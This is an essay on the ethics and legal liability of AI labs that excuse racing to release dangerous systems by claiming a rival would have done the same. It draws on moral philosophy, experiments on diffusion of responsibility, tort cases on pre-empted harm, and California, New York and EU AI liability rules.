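Defenders of the excuse can reply that the group remains responsible. The catastrophe would not have happened if A and B had both held back, so we can blame the pair without blaming either lab for failing to hold back alone, which would have prevented nothing. The philosopher Frank Jackson made this kind of argument in the 1980s. In his example, everyone on a road is driving too fast, but anyone who slowed down alone would cause a crash. He argued that the drivers as a group are doing wrong, though each is right to keep up with the rest.

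The traffic example applies to a lab only if holding back alone would do damage, as slowing down in traffic would. In Simultaneous, holding back alone would do no good, but no damage either. Blaming the two companies as a pair is pointless unless it requires something of the companies themselves, because only they could have done what the pair should have done.

Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) offers a rule for people in this position. Each person should find out who else is willing to cooperate, then do their part in the best plan that group could carry out, given how everyone else will behave. In Surplus, if A and B are both willing to hold back, they should, because C's system alone can't bring down the grid. If only A is willing, its restraint won't save the grid, but the rule still requires A to have looked for a partner.

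Under Regan's rule, a lab must do more than predict that its rivals will release. It has to tell them it would hold back if they did, make that offer believable, and support rules that would bind them all. A conditional pause of the kind Irving describes would be one way to do this. If A made a serious offer and B refused it, A has a much better case than if both labs had kept quiet and each had assumed the other would release. A lab that lobbied against regulation has a weaker case, because it helped prevent the only arrangement under which its restraint would have mattered.

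The rule is hard to apply when a lab can't tell whether a competitor's refusal is sincere or a bargaining position, or when talking to competitors might break the law. These problems might make an attempt fail, but they don't excuse a lab that never tried.

### George the chemist

Glover and Parfit were both concerned with the outcomes of one act or of several. Bernard Williams thought this leaves out the person who acts. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J.J.C. Smart, he describes George, a chemist in poor health with a young family and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will push the research forward more eagerly.

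If only outcomes matter, George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams objected that it can't be that obvious. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. George's opposition to these weapons is also one of the commitments that make his life his own. If only outcomes mattered, he would have to set it aside whenever someone else's plans meant that acting on it would make things worse, and he would then have no commitments of his own.

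On this view, B, not A, is responsible for what B would have done. If A releases, A has killed people. If A refuses and B releases, B has killed them and A has failed to prevent it, which is a different thing for A to have done even if the number of deaths is the same.

Glover discussed a similar idea, which he took from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover suspected that people who reason this way care too much about their own moral purity. Williams replied in a 1976 essay on moral self-indulgence that someone who refuses to make weapons may be thinking about the weapons and the people they would kill, not about his own virtue.

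Williams didn't think that integrity always outweighs the consequences. He paired George's case with that of Jim, a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams was inclined to accept that Jim should do it. But the prisoners are begging Jim to take the offer, and nineteen of them will live if he does. In the four race cases, nobody has asked A to release its system, and the release saves no lives.

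George's story also supports the excuse less than it seems to. George has a reason to accept the job, because his replacement would be worse than he is. A has no such reason in the race cases, where the rival's system is equally dangerous. If George may refuse even though refusing makes things worse, A was certainly allowed to hold back when doing so would have made things no worse. But this shows only that A was allowed to hold back. To show that A was required to, we need a rule against what it did.

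It is also doubtful whether a company can have integrity in Williams's sense, since a lab may have a published mission but has no life to organise around it. His argument applies more naturally to the chief executive who approves a launch or the engineer who carries it out. Each of them might be replaceable within a day and could offer the same excuse as the company. On Williams's view, the engineer can't settle the matter by pointing out that a colleague would have typed the same command.

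### A 15% risk or a 30% risk

People who defend working at a relatively careful lab usually make the same "better us than them" argument as George's colleague. Suppose they believe the risk of human extinction is 15% if their lab builds the first superhuman system and 30% if another lab does. It seems to follow that they should try to build it first.

The comparison assumes that somebody will build the system, that A will be first if it tries, that nobody builds another afterwards, and that A's entry doesn't change how dangerously anyone else behaves. The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions. Unless otherwise stated, the risk is 15% from A's system and 30% from B's.

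| Assumptions | Total risk if A stays out | Total risk if A races |
|---|---|---|
| A is certain to be first, and nobody builds afterwards | 30% | 15% |
| A has an even chance of being first, and nobody builds afterwards | 30% | 22.5% |
| The same, but the extra competition raises each lab's risk by a third | 30% | 30% |
| A is first, but B builds its system later anyway | 30% | 40.5% |
| A is certain to be first, but staying out would create a 50% chance that nobody builds | 15% | 15% |

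The fourth row treats the two risks as independent, so the chance that the world survives A's system and then B's is 0.85 × 0.70, or 59.5%. For A's entry to help, A would have to use its lead to cut the risk from B's later system from 30% to less than about 18%, perhaps by sharing safety research or winning support for regulation. Defenders of the careful labs hope for such effects, and few of them expect the first lab to keep a monopoly. But then the argument depends on how much influence A will have, and the difference between 15% and 30% is very weak evidence of that.

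The last row includes the possibility that nobody builds the system, which the comparison leaves out. A defender may say that one lab's withdrawal would barely make that more likely. A critic may say that if a company gave up billions of dollars because it feared causing human extinction, governments and the staff of other labs would take notice. They disagree about how much one lab's withdrawal would raise the chance that nobody builds the system, and neither side has good evidence for its estimate.

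William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years before resigning, defines racing in *Principles for the AGI Race* as taking an otherwise harmful action because it is better for the world if you win than if someone else does. He would allow racing only under strict conditions. A lab that races should write down when it would stop, keep checking whether its rivals are really close, seriously try alternatives such as negotiation, and include people without money or power at stake in the decision.

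Saunders also wants a wide margin for error. He suggests that benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms don't justify imposing a serious risk on other people, but that benefits ten times as large might. Even on the assumptions most favourable to it, the 15% lab removes a 30% risk by imposing a 15% one, a ratio of two. Saunders thinks a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the world would probably have been too high for the first atomic bomb test, and 15% is 150 times that.

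His model is Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb, and resigned once it was clear that Hitler wouldn't. Rotblat treated the claim about the rival as a condition of his work. A lab that doesn't check whether the claim is still true, or that carries on when it isn't, was never relying on it.

Vitalik Buterin's worry about two sides that are each convinced they are right applies to this calculation too. He appeals to the golden rule, that we should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and cites an earlier essay by Scott Alexander against him. In it, Alexander praised reasoned debate as an "asymmetric weapon", which works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. A lab's belief that it is the careful one doesn't work better for labs that are right. If A and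 B both put themselves at 15% and the other at 30%, both will race, and at least one is mistaken.

### Is building it like murder?

Some critics of the labs reject the whole calculation. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz called racing to build superintelligence under present conditions "rather deontologically evil". A deontological rule forbids a kind of act, such as murder or lying, even when breaking the rule would have somewhat better results. Mowshowitz is not a deontologist, and he adds that "You might want to do it anyway" if the harms and benefits make it necessary, but he rules out pretending that the act has stopped being wrong.

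His position allows the justification but not the excuse, because a lab that claimed to have done something evil for a good enough reason would still be obliged to tell the public what that reason was.

If several people are planning to kill Bob, it is still wrong for me to try to kill him first, even if my method gives him a slightly better chance of surviving. Critics of the labs argue that building a machine that might kill everyone is a worse act of the same kind, and that it isn't permissible just because others are building one too.

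Those who reject the analogy point out that Bob lives if nobody murders him, whereas a lab that declines to race may leave everyone facing the same danger from someone else. They prefer to compare the lab to a surgeon whose operation may kill a dying patient but reduces the patient's overall chance of death. They add that labs don't intend to kill anyone, and that rules which evolved for everyday life may be a poor guide to a danger no society has faced before.

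The first point doesn't address the version in which others are already after Bob. The surgeon example is a better reply, but patients normally consent to operations. A surgeon may have to presume consent when a patient is unconscious and there is no time to wait. The public can answer, and the labs have had years to ask it, at least through legislatures. Jim's prisoners could also tell him what they wanted.

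Even if we accept the comparison with a surgeon, it helps only a lab that lowers the total risk. In the four race cases, A's system is exactly as dangerous as its rival's, so the comparison does not help A. A surgeon who performed and charged for a fatal operation that gave the patient no better chance could hardly defend himself by saying that another surgeon would have done the same.

In *What Deontological Bars?*, Alexander tries to work out which rule might apply. He considers whether it would be wrong to support a company whose product has an 80% chance of taking over the world, when a competitor's has a 90% chance of ending it. He starts with the idea that we shouldn't do things that would be bad if everyone did them. But it would be disastrous for Ukraine alone to disband its army, even though it would be good if every country did. So he adds an exception for cases where the norm has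 already broken down and following it would let your enemy take advantage of you.

By that standard, he thinks supporting the less dangerous company is allowed, since many companies and tens of thousands of employees are already building AI. He then notices that his rule would also allow someone to become a concentration camp guard to be slightly less brutal than the other guards. He sees that someone could refuse the job by acting as though everybody would follow their rule, but that brings back the problem of Ukraine's army. He does not resolve the difficulty.

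The two examples differ in who gets hurt. Ukraine's army fights invading soldiers, whereas the guard hurts prisoners who have done nothing to him, so only the army can claim self-defence. A lab that releases a dangerous system to beat a rival is closer to the guard, because it puts the public at risk.

Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes a later reply in which Alexander compares the careful labs to Ukraine, to nuclear powers that won't disarm alone, and to the less bad of two political parties. In one of Pace's own comparisons, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens starts a militia to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had broken up the cartels should reward the citizens' militia or arrest it too.

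Most people would say to arrest it. But Pace puts the reader in the place of a government that can stop both sides, and Ukraine has no such government to call on. So the choice between the analogies depends partly on whether anyone can stop all the labs. If someone can, it is better to ask them to do so, and joining the race looks much less like self-defence. If nobody can, Alexander's cases defend racing better. They still don't support the excuse, because nobody defends Ukraine's army by saying that the army makes no difference.

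### Do people act on the excuse?

Economists have tested whether "someone else would do it" makes people behave worse. In Armin Falk and Nora Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013), participants could take €10 and let a mouse be killed, or give up the money and save it. The mice were healthy, but a laboratory no longer needed them. When people decided alone, about 46% took the money. When a seller bargained with one buyer over the mouse's life, about 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. In a market with nine sellers and seven buyers, about 76% of sellers were.

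These results are weaker evidence about the excuse than they seem. When a seller faced only one buyer, nobody else could sell the mouse, so the seller could save it by refusing. Replaceability therefore can't explain the rise from 46% to 72%. It might explain the further rise to 76%, because a buyer in the larger market could go to another seller, but that difference is small. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later found evidence that much of the apparent effect of markets came from making the decision repeatedly.

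*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) describes an experiment closer to the race between labs. Some participants decided alone whether to take money or save one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and if even one member took the money, all eight mice died. A significantly larger share of participants took the money in the groups. The same pattern appeared when the harm was the loss of a charitable donation, and the effect grew when participants repeated the experiment. The effect depended largely on whether people believed their own choice would decide the outcome.

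The group design matches a Simultaneous case with eight labs, where any one release is enough. If each of the other seven members had a 46% chance of taking the money, the chance that all seven would refuse was just over 1%. Someone who cared only about the difference their choice made to the mice would almost certainly have taken the money. Many people refused anyway, which suggests that they cared about what they did themselves, as Williams thought people should.

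Bartling and Özdemir named the excuse in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets: Social Norms and the Replacement Excuse* (2023). They compared people who knew that someone else could take a selfish action if they declined it with people who could not be replaced. The replaceable people were more likely to act selfishly, but only where no social norm clearly marked the action as immoral.

That protection appears to have a limit. In another experiment, reported in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Andreas Ziegler, Giorgia Romagnoli and Theo Offerman let each trader make several deals, so one willing trader could easily take over business that a more scrupulous one turned down. Moral restraint collapsed in these markets, and the researchers attributed this mainly to the thought that others would trade anyway. An AI lab with a popular product can likewise serve nearly all the customers that a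 rival gives up.

All these experiments involved small sums and individuals acting for themselves. No participant had a board, a regulator or a safety policy, or was risking their own life along with everyone else's. The experiments also measured what people do, and we can't infer from that whether the excuse is a good one.

If Bartling and Özdemir's result carries over to AI companies, the excuse will tempt people most while there is no settled view that releasing a system known to be misaligned is wrong. Alexander thinks any norm against supporting an AI company has already broken down. The norm against releasing a misaligned system knowingly is narrower and may have held up better, since the labs' own safety policies commit them to something like it. Each lab that breaks this norm and says a rival would have done the same makes the excuse more tempting for the next lab.

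## Deciding liability and compensation when the harm was coming anyway

Suppose the victims of a catastrophe sue lab A for damages. A judge who agrees that the release was wrong still has to decide how much A must pay. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, separates three questions:

1. Did the lab's release cause the harm?
2. If so, is the lab legally responsible for it?
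3. If so, how much must the lab pay, given that others may be responsible too?

The first question is about what happened, and under the NESS test the answer for lab A is yes in all four race cases. The other two are about what is fair. Here, a lab found to have caused the harm can still argue that it owes the victims nothing because they were about to suffer the same loss anyway.

Wright (2003), in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, calls the rule behind this argument the no-worse-off limitation. A defendant who wrongfully caused a harm is not liable if the harm would almost certainly have happened without anyone's wrongful conduct. Wright treats this as a limit on legal responsibility, the second question, but it often comes up under the third, when a judge values the victim's loss.

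Wright and Puppe note that people often confuse the limitation with the but-for test. One difference is that the but-for test puts the burden of proof on the victims, whereas the limitation requires A to show that the harm was almost certain anyway. The American judge Learned Hand wrote of a lone wrongdoer, "let him unravel the casuistries resulting from his wrong." If there was a 60% chance that a blameless rival would have caused the same catastrophe, the victims lose under the but-for test but recover everything under the limitation.

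The other difference is that the limitation ignores harm that someone else's wrong would have caused. This matters a great deal in a race between careless labs.

Wright recognises two further limits on responsibility, but neither helps A. One applies when the harm happened only because a highly unexpected event intervened, and in Standby, rival B's system did not intervene. The other applies when the harm did not come from the risk that made the conduct wrongful, but A's release was wrongful because of the risk that a misaligned system would attack.

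### How courts value a loss that was about to happen

The New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Elec. Co.* (1932) concerned a 14-year-old boy sitting on a girder about nineteen feet above the floor of a bridge. He lost his balance and grabbed an electric wire to save himself. The company normally shut off the current during the day, but the wire was live and the shock killed him.

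The judges had no doubt that the wire killed the boy. But according to Wright, they said the company would not be liable for his death if the fall would have killed him anyway. If the fall would have seriously injured him, the company would owe only the value of his life in that injured condition. The boy's own carelessness doesn't count as somebody else's wrong because, as Wright points out, people cannot sue themselves.

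To rely on this decision, A has to show that the harm to its victims was already imminent. Wright quotes a standard under which courts consider a future danger only if it was "so far advanced and so nearly certain" at the time of the accident that ignoring it would seem dishonest. The danger to a boy who has lost his grip on a girder may meet that standard, but the danger from a rival's launch doesn't if the rival's board has not yet voted on it.

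In *Baker v Willoughby*, decided by the House of Lords in 1969, a car had hit a man in 1964 and left him with a stiff leg. Three years later, before the trial, a robber shot him in the same leg and surgeons had to amputate it. The driver argued that he should pay only for the period up to the shooting, since the leg he had injured no longer existed.

The judges rejected the driver's argument. Lord Reid reasoned that the law compensates a man for what he can no longer do, such as walking freely or earning as much as before, and the amputation had not restored any of that. Lord Pearson pointed out that accepting the argument would leave part of the man's loss uncompensated. Suppose the car accident cut the man's earnings from £20 a week to £12, and the shooting cut them again to £8. The robbers injured a man who was already lame, so they would owe only the last £4 a week. If the driver could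 stop paying his £8 a week from the day of the shooting, nobody would owe it, although a wrongdoer had caused the loss.

In *Jobling v Associated Dairies Ltd* (1981), the House of Lords faced the same problem with an illness instead of a robber. Jobling hurt his back at work in 1973 and lost half his earning capacity. In 1976 he developed an unrelated spinal disease that left him unable to work at all. His employer did not have to pay for the earnings he would have lost to the disease anyway. Courts already reduce awards for future earnings because illness or other misfortunes might have cut a career short, and when the illness arrives before the trial, the court can use what happened instead of estimating the risk.

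Wright uses the no-worse-off limitation to explain why the two results differ, since the shooting was a wrong and the disease wasn't. Lord Wilberforce, one of the judges in *Jobling*, doubted Lord Reid's reasoning and thought that no universally fair rule could cover all such cases. He also asked how a court could decide whether a later event was somebody's fault if the alleged culprit was not before it. In Standby rival, the court would have to decide whether lab B, which is not before it, would have been at fault for a launch that never took place.

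According to LawTeacher's *Jobling v Associated Dairies*, a study guide updated in March 2026, *Jobling* is still good law in England and Wales, and *Baker* is confined to its own facts, which involved a wrongful later event. A lab in Standby rival would have a weaker argument than the driver in *Baker*, because the robber actually shot the man, whereas lab B did nothing.

### If the rival would also have been at fault

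Allowing a deduction for a second wrong can leave the victims with nothing. In Late rival, B's system arrives after the damage is done. In an English case cited in *Baker*, a driver hit a car that already needed a respray because of an earlier collision. He owed nothing, because the respray would have covered his damage too. A court might treat B the same way, since the grid was already down. If A can also deduct the loss that B was about to cause, neither lab pays.

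In Simultaneous, each lab would deduct the harm that the other was causing at the same moment. The torts scholar David Fischer, whom Wright quotes, calls it manifestly unfair to deny an innocent victim compensation by "allowing each wrongdoer to assert the wrong of the other."

Wright's solution is to compare what happened with a world in which nobody did wrong. In that world neither lab releases a misaligned system, so the victims lose nothing. A's lawyers would prefer a comparison with a world in which only A behaves properly and B still releases its system, and they could argue that A should answer only for its own conduct.

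Even on that comparison, A made the victims worse off in one respect. Wright imagines a carelessly built dam that bursts and destroys a house just before a fire started by lightning would have reached it. A homeowner without fire insurance lost only what the fire was about to destroy. But if he was insured against fire, the flood deprived him of the insurance money, and the dam's owner should pay.

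An English court reasoned similarly in 1506. A man had moved a parson's corn into a barn to save it from straying cattle, and the corn perished there. He had to pay, although he had meant well, because if the cattle had eaten the corn, their owner would have had to compensate the parson. In Standby rival, A's release likewise deprived the victims of a claim against B, as in Prosser's account of the car with no brakes.

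But a claim against B is worth only what B can pay. Lord Pearson made the same point about the robbers in *Baker*, who might have been penniless or impossible to find. If B is a start-up with $100 million, A could argue that it deprived the victims of only $100 million. Wright avoids this problem by comparing what happened with a world free of wrongs, so B's finances don't matter.

The rival might also be immune from suit. *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1990), which Wright discusses, concerned a woman who died of cancer after smoking for four decades. Federal law barred claims that cigarette makers had failed to warn smokers after 1965. The court refused to let Liggett escape liability for its earlier conduct just because its later, protected conduct might have been enough to kill her. Wright concludes that conduct that would normally create liability is still a wrong when the person responsible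 is immune. A therefore couldn't use the government's immunity as a reason to deduct the harm that a government lab would have done.

Suppose instead that B tested its system as thoroughly as anyone could and the flaw was impossible to find. B's release would not have been careless, so if it was almost certain to cause the same harm, A would owe nothing under Wright's rule. The excuse therefore works best for a careless lab with a careful rival, although labs usually talk about the danger from less careful ones. It doesn't work in the four race cases, where the labs are equally well informed and their systems share a flaw, because if A was careless to release, B would have been too. Greater similarity between the labs makes it more plausible that B would have caused the same harm, but it also weakens the case for reducing what A owes.

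Scholars also disagree about whether American courts would allow the deduction for a blameless rival. A draft of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* applied the two-fires rule even where the second cause was innocent, and cited seven cases in support. Wright found that the judges had rejected his limitation in only one of them, *Basko v. Sterling Drug* (1969), and didn't need to do so to decide the case. In several of the others, nobody had proved that the harm would have happened anyway. Fischer, whose earlier work the draft quoted, had changed his mind after studying cases of preemption. Wright is defending his own theory, but the decisions he describes give the draft little support.

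### Dividing a loss of $900 million

Suppose the catastrophe destroys property worth $900 million and all the owners survive to sue. Both labs were careless, and in the Standby rival case, B's system would have done the same damage on the same day. The table shows what the owners can recover in the two cases.

| Rule | Simultaneous | Standby rival |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability for each cause | Up to $900 million from either lab, but no more than $900 million in total | $900 million from A |
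| Equal division among the causes | $450 million from each lab | $900 million from A |
| Deduction for any harm that was coming anyway | Nothing | Nothing |
| Deduction only for harm that was coming without anyone's wrong | No deduction, so $900 million in total | No deduction, so $900 million from A |

Under full liability, a lab that pays the owners the whole sum can usually recover part of it from the other lab. The difference between the first two rules therefore matters most if B is bankrupt. A then has nobody to share the $900 million it owes under full liability, whereas under equal division it owes $450 million and the owners bear the rest.

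In Standby rival, A has nobody to share the loss with, because B caused none of it. Wright wrote in an email exchange that other wrongdoers share liability if their conduct was also an actual cause, but not if something preempted it. A might point out that its degree of responsibility can be as low as 1/2 in this case, but that number isn't a share of the loss. If a judge treated it as one, nobody would have to compensate the owners for $450 million of their loss.

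Deducting any harm that was coming anyway gives the worst results. The owners recover nothing in either case, although a careless lab destroyed their property. In Simultaneous, they would have recovered the full amount from A if B had behaved properly, so the second wrongdoer leaves them worse off.

These figures would change if B were blameless. If B's system would almost certainly have destroyed $600 million of the same property, A would owe the remaining $300 million, just as the electricity company would have owed something for a boy who was about to be crippled. If B's system would have destroyed all of it four months later, A would owe for the loss of its use during those months, about $15 million at 5% a year.

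The choice of rule matters even more when it is uncertain whether the blameless rival would have caused the same harm. Suppose again that there was a 60% chance that B would have destroyed everything at the same time. A court that reduced damages in proportion to that chance, as courts do for future earnings, would award $360 million. The award would be nothing under the but-for test and $900 million under the limitation.

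A lab might also claim that its release spared people something worse. Wright considers a man who misses a plane because somebody wrongfully broke his leg, and the plane then crashes. The man can still recover for his leg, because the person who broke it has no right to charge him for the rescue. Similarly, suppose A's system wrecks people's houses, and this stops B from releasing a system that would have killed the owners but left the houses standing. A still owes the owners for their houses.

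### Causal wording in AI statutes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several kinds of behaviour, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control.

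SB 53's wording doesn't appear to require but-for causation, because an act can contribute to a harm without being necessary for it. In *Burrage*, Scalia contrasted "results from" with "contributes to", which he said Congress could have used if it had wanted a looser test. California's courts don't have to follow him when they read a state law, but the contrast helps anyone arguing that SB 53 covers a replaceable lab. In Surplus, each of the three systems contributes a third of the seized computers, and in Standby rival, only A's system contributes anything.

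SB 53 also contains a limited version of the excuse. Dangerous information from a model doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if it is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model." A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data, so a lab can point to a library book that contains the same information, but not to a rival's chatbot. The exception covers only information and wouldn't apply to an attack by the system itself.

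The $900 million loss is below the $1 billion threshold, so the incident meets the definition only if it also kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The threshold applies to the whole incident, not to each lab's share. If the three labs in Surplus together destroyed $1.2 billion of property, none of them could avoid the definition by claiming that its own third was only $400 million.

A lab's lawyers might have more to argue about after a catastrophe. Developers must report critical safety incidents, which include harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk." "Resulting from" resembles the phrase in *Burrage*, so a lab might say that it had nothing to report because the harm would have happened anyway. That reading would be strained, because the harm has to result from the risk, and the definition of the risk requires only a material contribution.

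Most of the duties in SB 53 apply before any harm occurs. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Victims of a catastrophe get no new right to sue for damages, so they would still have to rely on ordinary tort law and its tests of causation.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used different words, covering deaths, injuries and losses "caused or materially enabled" by a developer. If another person had intervened to inflict the harm, the developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in it. Neither phrase obviously requires but-for causation, though one could argue that "caused" does. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 with an agreement to amend it, and the amendments brought it much closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January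 2027.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to an injured person doesn't shrink because somebody else's act also caused the damage. In Simultaneous, that should stop A from using B's release to reduce what it owes. In Standby rival, B's release never happened, so the rule doesn't directly apply. The injured person has to prove that the defect caused the damage, and national courts would have to decide whether the replacement claim defeats that proof. The directive compensates only natural persons, so a power company couldn't use it to recover its own losses.

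AI developers already face lawsuits over individual deaths. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. This defense relies on the boy's condition, whereas the replacement claim relies on what a competitor would have released. The difference would matter if the case reached damages. An existing illness can reduce an award, as Jobling's disease did, but under Wright's rule the prospect of another company carelessly releasing a chatbot could not.

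### When nobody is left to sue

Damages require a harm, somebody to claim for it and a defendant who can pay. If a catastrophe kills everyone, there is no claimant and no court. Even a much smaller catastrophe could cause more damage than a lab can pay for. A company with $10 billion that causes a $900 billion loss can pay only about 1% of it, so the prospect of damages gives it too little reason to be careful. The law therefore has to act before the harm occurs.

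Wright points out that tort law can do this to some extent, because a court can issue an injunction against a wrong that is about to happen. But someone has to know about the danger in time and persuade a judge that it is imminent. In Standby rival, the victims would also need an order against B.

Criminal law can punish conduct that hasn't yet injured anyone. Wright adds that the no-worse-off limitation would rarely apply in criminal cases, because a crime wrongs the public as well as any victims. But if the prosecution must prove that a death resulted from the release, the lab can still use the excuse under the but-for test, as the heroin dealer did in *Burrage*. The excuse wouldn't work against an offence of knowingly releasing a system that poses a serious risk, because that crime would be complete at the moment of release.

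A regulator could also charge labs for the risks they impose. Suppose A and B release on the same day, each system has a 10% chance of causing the $900 million loss, and the loss can happen only once. Each lab would pay $90 million for its own risk. A would object that this ignores B, and that A should pay only for the risk it adds.

If the two systems fail independently, the objection makes little difference. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% with B alone and 19% with both, so A adds nine percentage points and would pay $81 million. But if both systems have the same flaw and would fail together, the chance is 10% whether one lab releases or both do. Neither lab then adds to the risk the other already creates, so a regulator that charged only for added risk would collect nothing, even though the public faces an expected loss of $90 million. To avoid this, the regulator has to charge each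 lab for the danger of its own system, whatever its rivals do.
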